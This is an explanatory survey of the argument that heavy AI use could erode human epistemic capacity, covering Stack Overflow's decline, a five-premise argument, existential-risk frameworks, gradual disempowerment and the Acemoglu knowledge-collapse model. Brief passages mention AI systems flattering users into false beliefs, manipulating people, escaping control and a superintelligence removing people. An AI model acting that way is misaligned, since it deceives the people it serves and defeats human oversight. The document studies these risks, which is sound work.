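# Loss of human epistemic capacity as a catastrophic risk from AI

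## What the argument claims

Loss of human epistemic capacity is a proposed catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Epistemic capacity is the ability of people and their institutions to form accurate beliefs, check claims and make new discoveries. Some economists, scientists and researchers of extreme risks think heavy use of AI could wear down this ability, even while AI gives individuals better advice and helps laboratories publish more. Many others, including the heads of leading AI companies, expect AI to speed up discovery enormously.

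The standard example is programming. Ten years ago, a programmer stuck on a strange error would post it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Strangers replied, corrected one another and voted on the replies. Someone who hit the same error two years later found the whole exchange. Cornelißen (2026) recalls in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that this included the comment warning that the fix had stopped working from version 3 on. Today the same programmer pastes the error into an AI assistant and within seconds gets an answer fitted to their code. This is better for that programmer, but the answer stays in their chat history, where nobody else will find it.

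Stack Overflow received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month. It received 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026. AI can't explain the whole decline, because the count had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, and many users blame moderators who were quick to close beginners' questions. To isolate the effect of AI, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was little help at the time. Relative to those sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% on average after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% within six months. The remaining posts received the same votes as before, which suggests that good posts were disappearing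 along with poor ones.

### Capacity, production and progress

Any harm in this case falls on strangers, both the next person with the same error and the beginner who used to learn by reading other people's questions. So choices that benefit each individual can leave the group worse off. Something similar may be happening in research. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, an essay on work by Evans and co-authors, reports that scientists who use AI write more papers, collect more citations and win promotion sooner, while AI-assisted research as a whole clusters on a smaller set of questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may simply adopt AI sooner.

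A second distinction is between production, the number of papers and results, and progress, the growth of understanding and useful capability. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with geology. Before geologists accepted that continents move, they tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of additional papers on cooling would have led them to plate tectonics. Yearly output of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress held steady or slowed on the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor collect. Those measures are rough. For example, the share of Nobel-winning discoveries published within the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015, which could mean that scientists are making fewer great discoveries or that committees are taking longer to recognise them.

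Nobody misled the programmer in the example, so the problem differs from political misinformation. The nearest established term is epistemic security, which *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines as a society's collective ability to produce and deal in reliable information. Much of the writing on epistemic security is about fake videos, elections and distrust of the press. *Epistemic security*, GFMD's guide to supporting news media, distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system by which a society comes to know things. A forged video that swings a vote is a problem of content. Forgery affects epistemic capacity only when it damages the means of finding things out, for example if fake case reports became so common that doctors could no longer track a real epidemic.

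### The five premises

Getting from a deserted programming forum to a catastrophe takes five premises.

1. AI use changes how people learn, search and check.
2. The change lowers the stock of shared knowledge, or the ability to add to it.
3. AI does not supply what is lost.
4. Institutions do not correct the trend in time.
5. The loss is severe and lasting enough to be a catastrophe.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions.

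The dispute over the forum begins with premise 2. In a reply that Slashdot (2026) reprinted in *Stack Overflow*, the company's head of community objected that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". Kallel and El Louadi (2026) also note in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the same figures would appear if programmers had moved their reasoning into private chats and company wikis. They add that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. Both points are fair, though knowledge in a private wiki is of little use to outsiders.

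AI may have drawn advanced questions away from the site as well as trivial ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had dropped from about a third to under 7%, and the share of advanced ones had risen from 15% to about 54%. They conclude that the more complex knowledge persists. But the total number of questions has collapsed, and Cornelißen counts 4,166 on the whole site in December 2025. If the Python shares held across the site, advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

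Premise 3 depends on what AI can do, so it is the premise that technical progress is most likely to weaken. Stack Overflow is already testing an exchange where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, share and verify solutions. If such an exchange grows and stays open, it might replace much of what the forum provided. But AI can supply a correct answer, or even a discovery, without giving anyone the ability to tell whether it is correct.

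Narayanan and Kapoor take the early premises seriously but do not accept the fourth. They think AI has so far been an unhealthy shock to science, yet they are "optimistic that scientific norms and processes will catch up in the long run". They suggest this could happen if AI makes papers so easy to write that universities have to stop rewarding researchers for the number they produce. When their essay appeared in mid-2025, a reader objected that it dealt with current language models, whereas the AI leaders they were answering had much more capable future systems in mind. The objection counts against any case for premise 3 that relies on the weaknesses of a particular generation of models.

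One can also accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 5. Even if programmers share less and the profession is slower to learn the quirks of new tools, the old archive is still there. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) puts it at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Manuals and source code also remain, and a company that badly needed the missing knowledge could pay people to work it out again. The harm would be real but far from catastrophic. Kallel and El Louadi hold a similar position about knowledge in general. They consider the depletion of shared knowledge a credible danger, but say that collapse follows only if people cut their learning sharply once AI meets their immediate needs, and that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties may prevent this.

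Each premise matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the probability of the whole argument is found by multiplying the probability of each premise given the ones before it. To use made-up numbers, someone might assign 90% to premise 1, 70% to premise 2, 50% each to premises 3 and 4, and 20% to premise 5, which gives the whole argument a probability of about 3%. That person would think the argument very probably wrong, but might still reasonably want governments to spend money on the risk.

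### Three strengths of the claim

Optimists argue that AI should speed up scientific discovery. In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) describe much of research as a search through enormous numbers of possibilities, such as the ways a protein can fold or the compounds that might kill a bacterium, and AI is very good at narrowing such searches. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the economists' model, scientific productivity is the product of four factors, which are how well researchers find questions, generate ideas, design tests and carry them out. A tool that doubled all four would raise productivity sixteenfold. Later researchers also build on new ideas, so even a modest lasting gain compounds. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to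 fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Agrawal and colleagues are more cautious, because they expect human judgment to remain indispensable at some stages over the next decade or so, but they too think AI is already changing how science produces knowledge.

A product also shrinks when one of its factors does. If AI doubled three of the four factors but the remaining one fell to an eighth, say because few people could still judge which questions were worth asking, the loss would exactly cancel the gains. Pessimists differ a good deal about how far such a decline might go, and rough numbers help in comparing their positions. Suppose a field makes ten important discoveries a decade without AI, and enthusiasts promise fifty with it.

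The weakest version of the claim is that AI advances science less than promised. Blekhman argues roughly this in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, saying that earlier technologies also fell short of their champions' predictions and that the dramatic acceleration AI leaders expect soon is unlikely to come on schedule. Someone can believe all of this and still regard AI as a clear benefit to science.

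A stronger version of the argument is that AI lowers the absolute rate of discovery, so that the field makes seven discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons this could happen. When too many papers are published, readers turn to work that is already famous. Researchers who use AI tools badly publish errors that others build on; machine-learning mistakes had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before chatbots arrived. And a model that predicts well can keep a wrong theory in use, as when astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding more and more small circles to the planets' paths. However, their figures on the slowdown mostly compare progress with the papers, money and people that go into science, and they concede that the trend in total progress is less clear. Their evidence therefore fits the weak version at least as well as this one.

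In the strongest version of the argument, AI destroys people's ability to make discoveries, so that a field produces nothing and nobody remains who could restart it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built an economic model with a long-run outcome in which "all human knowledge is ultimately destroyed" if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut back their learning steeply enough in response. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a milder outcome, "hypernormal science", in which researchers get ever better at prediction within existing theories while becoming less able to ask new kinds of question.

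Counting discoveries doesn't show who makes them. AI might raise the imaginary field from ten discoveries to a hundred while the people in it lost the ability to make or check any. The strongest version would then be true of humans but false of science as a whole, and the argument would depend mostly on premise 3, which concerns whether machines that discover things are an adequate replacement for people who can.

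### What would count as a catastrophe

Writers on extreme risks use the word "catastrophe" in more than one sense. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such outcomes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a surviving civilisation locked into a terrible form. A global catastrophe, more loosely, is serious damage to human well-being around the world, from which people may recover.

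Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that an existential catastrophe could happen slowly, or without anyone noticing, as humanity loses its potential. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the choice may already have ensured a very bad future. Ord also holds that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if people could otherwise have achieved far more.

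By that standard, whether progress can recover matters more than how fast it goes. Making seven discoveries a decade instead of ten, indefinitely, would mostly delay the future. A century with no discoveries would be dreadful, but it would not be an existential catastrophe either if people then recovered. Permanent stagnation would be one, even if people lived comfortably.

The loss could also do harm indirectly, as a risk factor, which the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines as a condition that makes existential catastrophe more likely. A society that had lost the habit of checking its machines' conclusions might misjudge a new pathogen or a dangerous weapon that an earlier generation would have understood in time. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that societies need a minimum level of epistemic security to cope with the dangers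 they face, and that this minimum is rising. On this argument, a society could fall below the minimum even if its epistemic security stayed the same. Premise 5 is much easier to defend in this form, since a partial and temporary loss would be enough if it came at the wrong moment.

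## Where existential-risk writers place the loss of human knowledge

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, one of which he called permanent stagnation. In this class humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest possible level of productivity and control over nature. Progress might level off for good, or civilisation might lose much of its present technology and never recover it.

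Whether a lasting loss of human epistemic capacity would amount to stagnation depends largely on whose progress counts. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life", while most writing on AI speaks of humanity. If AI systems went on making discoveries after people had lost the ability, intelligent life from Earth might still reach technological maturity, and on a literal reading there would be no stagnation. The outcome could still be terrible, and Bostrom has a separate class, flawed realisation, for a civilisation that reaches maturity in an irreparably bad form. But anyone who puts the loss of human knowledge in that class has to explain why it is bad without relying on a shortage of discoveries.

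A loss of knowledge qualifies much more easily as what Ord calls a risk factor, something that raises the total risk of existential catastrophe. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which would probably not kill everyone but could push governments to build more dangerous weapons and stop them cooperating against other threats. A risk factor's importance is the difference it makes to the total risk. To use made-up numbers, if a society that reasons well faces a 10% chance of existential catastrophe this century and one that reasons badly faces 12%, bad reasoning adds two percentage points, which is a lot for something that would never destroy a civilisation by itself. Ord calls conditions that lower the risk "security factors", and a healthy ability to check claims is a natural candidate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applied the concept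 of a risk factor to AI and cites an early report on epistemic security by Seger and others.

### Enfeeblement and eroded epistemics

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists eight speculative hazards that could contribute to existential risk from AI, and two of them concern knowledge. Enfeeblement occurs when "know-how erodes" because people delegate more and more important work to machines. Eroded epistemics is "a reduction in rationality" caused by a flood of misinformation or by AI systems that are very good at persuading and manipulating people. A country could suffer from one without the other. For example, its citizens might be well informed about politics but unable to run a power station without AI.

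In their account, competition drives enfeeblement. Organisations hand decisions to AI to keep pace with a world that is speeding up. Workers lose their economic role and find it hard to get back into industries that have automated. People then have few incentives to acquire knowledge or skills, because nobody will pay for them. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, people learn less because good AI advice leaves them less to gain from learning.

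Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that an enfeebled humanity would be worse off for losing knowledge, even if machines looked after it perfectly. They appeal to objective list theory, the view in moral philosophy that certain things are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. Knowledge is usually on the list. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters won't be persuaded by this, but may still care about their other point, that enfeebled people would have less control over the future.

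Their paper also contains a formula that shows how a loss of knowledge could matter indirectly:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

They describe the equation as notional. The multiplication signs only indicate that the terms interact, so it isn't meant for calculations with real data. It is still useful for thinking about risks such as a chemical leak. The hazard is the chemical, exposure is the number of people living near the plant, and vulnerability is their lack of protective clothing. The ability to cope includes the engineers who can work out which valve has failed. If the plant replaced those engineers with a system that handles every ordinary fault, the chemical and the neighbours would be unchanged, but an unusual fault would be more dangerous. Taken literally, the equation implies that halving the ability to cope doubles the risk, which makes the loss of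 that ability a risk factor in Ord's sense.

A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separated the two hazards. It groups the dangers under four causes: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Enfeeblement appears under races, in a passage on the automated economy, and the erosion of "consensus reality" under malicious use, alongside propaganda and bioterrorism.

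The new arrangement affects how one would address each problem. Hendrycks and colleagues propose countering malicious use by restricting access to dangerous models, detecting disinformation campaigns and making developers legally liable. These measures do little about enfeeblement, where the AI may be honest and useful and nobody has bad intentions. To address races, they suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Some losses of epistemic capacity fit neither category well because they involve neither deception nor a race. For example, they imagine fact-checking systems that work as intended, so that the public comes to depend on them entirely and is helpless if they fail or are hacked.

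The 2023 paper also describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself, with AI making society's problems move faster and grow more complicated until the only workable response is to rely on AI still more. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that research could speed up. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a human, which together might achieve many decades of progress in a few months. So the enfeebled humanity they describe would probably live among more discoveries than any earlier generation. Narayanan and Kapoor have a very different fear, that science itself will do worse.

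### Catastrophe by accumulation

The slow loss of human knowledge might not count as a catastrophe for Ord, who reserves the word for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh thinks this framing leaves something out, and distinguishes two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that requires getting rid of people. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

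Suppose farm ministries have let their plant pathologists retire without replacing them because an AI adviser handles the routine cases. Most farmers follow the same adviser, and reports of crop disease have become so unreliable that few people read them. Each of these changes is tolerable and might save money. Then a new wheat fungus arrives, and the adviser misidentifies it as a familiar one. A generation earlier, someone would have noticed the error within a few weeks, but now nobody catches it in time. The harvest fails in several countries, governments ban exports, and food riots bring down some of the institutions that might have organised a response.

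This resembles a risk factor, but a smaller trigger can be enough. With a risk factor, the eventual catastrophe is something like an engineered pandemic, which would be extremely dangerous in any society. In an accumulative catastrophe, Kasirzadeh argues, "a modest perturbation" may be enough because earlier damage has already made the system fragile. The hypothesis most needs support on why the harm would be permanent. The multi-country famine in the example would be a global catastrophe, but it isn't obvious why people could never recover from it. Kasirzadeh also sets aside where the critical thresholds lie, so a government can't yet use the hypothesis to judge how close it is to one.

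Kasirzadeh's argument makes it harder to separate existential risks from ordinary ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about AI's dangers, has contrasted existential risk with the ethical concerns raised by the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If harms accumulate, the same misinformation or loss of trust could be an ethical problem now and part of an existential one later. Kasirzadeh's catalogue of social risks includes misinformation, manipulation and mass surveillance, but not loss of skill or slower discovery.

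*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) fits knowledge into the same framework, listing "epistemic erosion" among its accumulative risks. It argues that no single use of AI does much damage, but AI can produce text far faster than people can verify it, so synthetic material gradually crowds out accurate, checkable information. People collectively lose the ability to form accurate shared beliefs, which leads to gradual disempowerment and "perhaps catastrophic risk". The "perhaps" seems right, because the argument assumes that verification stays slow while text gets easier to produce, and the entry itself mentions possible remedies such as watermarks on AI output and records of where data came from. The argument is also about public beliefs, and engineers could keep their skills and laboratories their standards even if the news became worthless.

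### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe in much more detail. The paper is about power, and it treats human knowledge both as something people lose and as something they would need in order to resist losing power.

They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The more important part, in their view, is that these systems can't run without people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Such an economy has to produce what people want, whatever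 the motives of those who run it.

States have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues trace universal schooling and the spread of political rights partly to those needs. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and they sometimes refuse. Culture also depended on people, because ideas had to exist in human minds. Useful knowledge, such as a recipe or a craft, spread because it helped the communities that adopted it, while an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them.

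AI could end this dependence. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies loses little if its schools decay. The closest precedent in the paper is the rentier state, a country that lives on income from oil or similar sources and so has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. The precedent is only suggestive, since Norway remained a responsive democracy after it found oil. AI might also follow existing bad incentives better than people do. Today, a company that profits from addictive products has to find employees willing to design and sell them, and AI workers might make that easy.

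Kulveit and colleagues describe one mechanism that bears directly on knowledge. In what they call anticipatory disinvestment, people stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. For example, a medical student might decide against becoming a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, because the training takes many years and the student expects AI to do the job by the end of it. A hospital with the same expectation might cut its training places. Ten years later, there would be too few radiologists, and the hospital would have to use AI even if it was worse than everyone had expected. Skill would be lost without anyone having relied too much on a machine, which gives premise 2 some support that doesn't depend on evidence that chatbots make people lazy.

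Rising incomes could hide the problem for a long time. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Even after that, people might remain rich through shares or government payments while losing influence over what the economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and consider even this an enormous loss of human potential. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy grows quickly.

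Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters who noticed this happening might still fail to stop it, because fixing one institution tends to put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they hear and think. Companies and countries that limit their use of AI also risk losing to competitors that don't.

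People can only use a vote or a regulation well if they understand what they are governing. The paper imagines a future in which AI systems draft laws for other AI systems to interpret, citizens cannot follow those laws without AI help, and financial markets are too fast and complicated for any human to regulate. A country in that position might still hold elections on schedule even though no voter could tell what a policy would do.

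The argument holds even if AI is honest and good at its job, and it gets stronger as AI improves. Most of the other arguments for the five premises weaken if AI can supply what people lose. Its weakness is that nobody has seen a modern society whose institutions do not need people, so the evidence has to come from partial cases like oil states. Some researchers have looked for evidence in individual behaviour instead. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents its randomised experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, though showing that a person gives up on a problem falls far short of showing that humanity will lose control of its institutions.

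In a related argument from 2025, Joshua Krook expects a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions, creativity or even care, because AI does all of these better. People would then slowly lose skills they now take for granted, including critical thinking. Krook considers this irrevocable decline of autonomy an existential risk in itself. Krook puts more weight than Kulveit and colleagues on how people would change, and less on who would hold power over them.

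### Epistemic risk as a subject of its own

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is devoted entirely to this problem. The 30 experts who wrote it include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Kellin Pelrine, as well as Kasirzadeh and Seger. The paper defines epistemic risks as threats to people's shared ability to reason well, arrive at accurate beliefs and keep "a healthy information environment". This is close to the definition of epistemic capacity used here, except that it does not mention making new discoveries.

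Existential-risk writers identify three mechanisms by which AI can erode human knowledge. AI can persuade and manipulate people, sometimes because a government or fraudster wants it to and sometimes by accident, as when a chatbot flatters a user into a false belief. AI also encourages cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Finally, AI output influences what people write and what later AI systems learn, which can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

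People have offloaded mental work since the invention of writing, but Yang and colleagues hold that AI enables this in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. An example from Kulveit and colleagues suggests how. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly decide that too. Someone who hands over both jobs may have no occasion to practise the judgment needed to notice a wrong answer.

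Yang and colleagues say the feedback mechanism already makes ideas more alike and may also lead to fragmentation. Both could happen at once. If everyone in a profession consults the same AI system, their views may converge. If different political or religious groups use different systems, each group may grow more uniform while the groups drift further apart.

The paper argues that the three mechanisms probably amplify one another, compounding the risk. This could happen if a voter gets used to letting an AI assistant summarise the news and becomes less likely to check a persuasive falsehood in the summary. The voter repeats the falsehood online, where other people and AI systems pick it up. Someone who later tries to check it finds the same claim in a dozen places and takes this as confirmation. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter, because the same assistant could also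 catch the falsehood before it spreads and tell the voter.

Yang and colleagues accept that possibility. They think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics" but that this will not happen by default. They warn of a risk and do not forecast that human reasoning will decline. They propose changes to the design of AI systems, to the ways people interact with them, and to institutions and wider incentives. They consider this urgent because humanity's ability to deal with other dangers, whether or not these come from AI, may depend on how well its institutions can still reason. On this view, the loss of epistemic capacity is a risk factor for those other dangers.

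Bengio also worked on *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues. The paper studies a similar harm, damage to a society's capacity to form shared judgments and act on them through accountable institutions, and places it between harms to individuals, such as fraud, and existential risks. For example, when a public agency invited comments on a proposed rule, officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knew and cared about the issue. Once AI can write such a letter for anyone in a minute, officials can no longer rely on that sign, even if every letter comes from a real citizen and contains nothing false.

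Such an agency would make worse rules, but a later government could redesign the process. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues still connect this to larger dangers, because weakened institutions leave a society less able to govern advanced AI or coordinate against a catastrophe. Their view differs from that of Yang and colleagues mainly in emphasis. Both describe damage that people could in principle repair, but that might be very harmful if something else went wrong before they did.

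### How experts rank the risk

A survey of 272 international experts gives some idea of how these concerns compare with other fears about AI. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports the survey, which was a Delphi study, meaning that experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, with one entry for overreliance and unsafe use and another for loss of human agency and autonomy.

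Neither of those is among the five risks that the experts expected to do the most severe harm in the next five years: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The list therefore includes a danger to public belief but not dependence on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues place enfeeblement under competition, but an expert who worries about companies racing each other is not necessarily thinking of lost know-how.

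The study's five-year horizon lowers the ratings of slow risks. If young doctors stop learning to read scans today, the loss may not be felt for twenty years, so an expert could think overreliance very dangerous in the long run and still rate it low. The headline finding is that, if things carried on as usual, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of the 24 risks. But Slattery explains that "catastrophic" here meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so the finding shows that experts expect serious trouble from AI but provides very little evidence about existential catastrophe.

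### Four roles for the same loss

These writers are often talking about different things, so they disagree less than it might appear. The table sorts them by the role that the loss of knowledge plays in their argument and by the kind of knowledge they have in mind. Several would fit more than one row.

| Role of the loss | Meaning | Authors | Knowledge at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The lasting loss is itself the catastrophe | Bostrom, Krook | Technological progress (Bostrom); personal skill and judgment (Krook) |
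| Cause | The loss helps to bring about disempowerment or collapse | Hendrycks and Mazeika; Kasirzadeh; Kulveit and colleagues; *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Working skills, understanding of institutions, public belief |
| Risk factor | The loss makes some other catastrophe more likely | Seger; Yang and colleagues | Public belief and collective reasoning |
| Societal harm | The loss damages institutions, perhaps reversibly | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Public debate and government |

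Science is nearly absent from the last column. Bostrom's stagnation category concerns technology in general, and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss research mainly as something that AI will speed up. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) comes closer, as it considers AI systems that produce knowledge themselves. It warns of "collective cognitive atrophy" and describes a possible future in which people depend completely on AI experts in fields they can no longer follow. It also warns that reliance on similar systems could favour certain ways of framing problems and weighing evidence.

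Kulveit and colleagues mention research only in passing, as another domain where an argument like theirs could apply. The argument would be that governments and companies that want new drugs or weapons have had to train scientists, who could also criticise official claims, teach students and pursue questions that interested nobody in power. If AI can do the research, the funders still get their drugs and weapons but have much less reason to pay for people who understand them. The loss of human knowledge would then depend heavily on how much people kept learning without that reward, which Acemoglu and colleagues have tried to model.

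## How better AI advice could drain shared knowledge

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns what is wrong with one patient and something about the disease that could help other doctors. The doctor is paid only for treating the patient. If an AI system can make the diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to work through the case, and other doctors lose what they could have learned from it.

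Acemoglu and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in February 2026. It is the most fully worked-out argument for premise 2, that AI use lowers the stock of shared knowledge. The model shows what would follow from certain assumptions about how people learn, and contains no estimates from data.

### Two kinds of knowledge

The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Each person estimates two numbers, one describing the world in general and one describing their own case. An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the true value.

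People do best when they get both the general estimate and their own case right. An accurate general estimate may help somewhat on its own, since a doctor with sound basic training can offer some treatment without a careful examination. But knowing only one's own case doesn't help, because a perfect list of symptoms is useless to someone with no idea what causes them. The two kinds of knowledge are therefore complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

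In each period, people first look at the general knowledge they inherited and decide how much effort to put into learning. This effort teaches them about their own case and, as a by-product, produces a little general knowledge. They also receive AI advice about their own case, and then they act. The community then pools the new general knowledge and passes it on to the next group.

Each person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect their own results, so people ignore it when deciding how hard to learn. Economists call this a learning externality, a benefit to others for which the learner gets no reward. As a result, people learn less than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

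In the model, AI only gives advice about a person's own case. The precision of that advice, τ_A, is one divided by the variance, so a higher τ_A means less error. In the basic version, AI adds nothing to general knowledge and does not help people share it. Acemoglu and colleagues justify this by arguing that the internet and older tools already spread general knowledge fairly well, and that the new thing AI agents offer is advice fitted to the individual.

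### How shared knowledge goes out of date

The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's best estimate of how the world works. It changes between periods as follows:

X′ = [Σ² + (X + λ_G·E)⁻¹]⁻¹

X′ is the stock in the next period. E is the community's total learning effort, and λ_G is the general knowledge gained per unit of effort, so λ_G·E is the flow of new general knowledge. Σ² measures how much the world changes from one period to the next, for example because new diseases appear. The formula adds the new knowledge to the old stock, takes the reciprocal to convert precision into uncertainty, adds Σ², and takes the reciprocal again to return to precision.

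Suppose Σ² is 0.1, and the stock and the flow of learning are both 5. Together they give a precision of 10, which is an uncertainty of 0.1. Change in the world adds another 0.1, which raises the uncertainty to 0.2 and lowers the precision to 5. A flow of 5 therefore keeps the stock at 5.

If AI halves the flow to 2.5 and it stays there, the stock drops to about 4.3 in the next period, then to 4.0, and settles near 3.9. The community loses only about a fifth of its knowledge, and the chance that its general estimate is right falls from about 97% to 95%. The loss is limited because vague knowledge goes out of date more slowly than precise knowledge. If someone knows a ship's position to within a mile, an hour's drift can make that knowledge out of date, but it makes almost no difference if they know only that the ship is in the Atlantic.

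So a fixed drop in learning does not cause collapse. For that, effort has to keep falling as knowledge falls.

In this formula, "knowledge collapse" means that old knowledge becomes useless because the world has changed, not that people forget it or lose the records. If the world did not change (Σ² = 0), the stock of knowledge could never shrink, so the model suits infectious disease or software much better than anatomy or arithmetic. The model also lets the world drift any distance from where it started. If change stayed within limits, old knowledge would always keep some value and the stock could not reach zero. The paper's description of all human knowledge being destroyed is therefore misleading, even for its own model.

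Decay can also be slow. If learning stopped completely in the example, the stock would fall from 5 to 2.5 after two periods and to 1 after eight, but it would never reach zero. Acemoglu and colleagues do not say how long a period lasts, so no one can use the model to predict when a collapse would come.

### Why people learn less

People keep learning until a little more effort would cost them more than it brings:

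B·G(X)·λ_I·g(σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ_A) = e^(α−1)

The right-hand side is the burden of a little more effort for someone already making effort e, and α sets how steeply that burden rises. The left-hand side is the reward for that extra effort. B is the extra payoff from getting both estimates right, G(X) is the chance that the general estimate is right, and λ_I is how much people learn about their own case from a unit of effort. The sum in brackets is everything they know about that case from prior knowledge (σ⁻²), their own effort and the AI. The function g gives the value of knowing slightly more, and it falls as the sum grows.

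Better AI advice raises τ_A, which lowers g and therefore the reward for learning, while better shared knowledge increases that reward by raising G(X). The general knowledge that a person's effort creates for others is an externality, so it does not appear in the condition.

How much people cut back on learning depends on the effort elasticity, the percentage by which their effort changes when the reward for it changes by one percent. In the model it equals 1/(α−1). Halving the reward halves effort if the elasticity is 1 and cuts it by 94% if the elasticity is 4.

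### When zero becomes a trap

An elasticity above 4 makes zero knowledge a stable trap. Suppose a community with a very small stock of knowledge learns just enough to keep it steady, and the stock then falls to a quarter of its size. The learning needed to maintain a small stock is proportional to the square of the stock, so the community now needs only a sixteenth as much. But the reward for learning has halved, because the chance of getting the general estimate right is proportional to the square root of the stock when the stock is small.

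With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to an eighth, which is twice what the community needs, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second, which is half of what the community needs, so knowledge keeps falling. At exactly 4, effort and the amount needed shrink at the same rate.

Below 4, then, a community with any general knowledge at all returns to a single healthy level. Above 4, a community approaches a healthy level if it starts above a dividing line, but its knowledge falls towards zero if it starts below. More accurate AI advice raises the line and lowers the healthy level until, at some accuracy, the two meet. Beyond that accuracy both disappear, and the community's knowledge falls towards zero from any starting point.

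Extending the earlier example shows how much the elasticity matters. Suppose the stock of knowledge starts at 5 and AI immediately cuts learning effort by half or by 90%. Effort then either stays at the new level or falls further as knowledge falls. For simplicity, the calculation ignores that each extra hour of a person's own learning is worth less than the one before. The table shows where the stock settles in each case.

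| Immediate cut in learning | Effort then stays fixed | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

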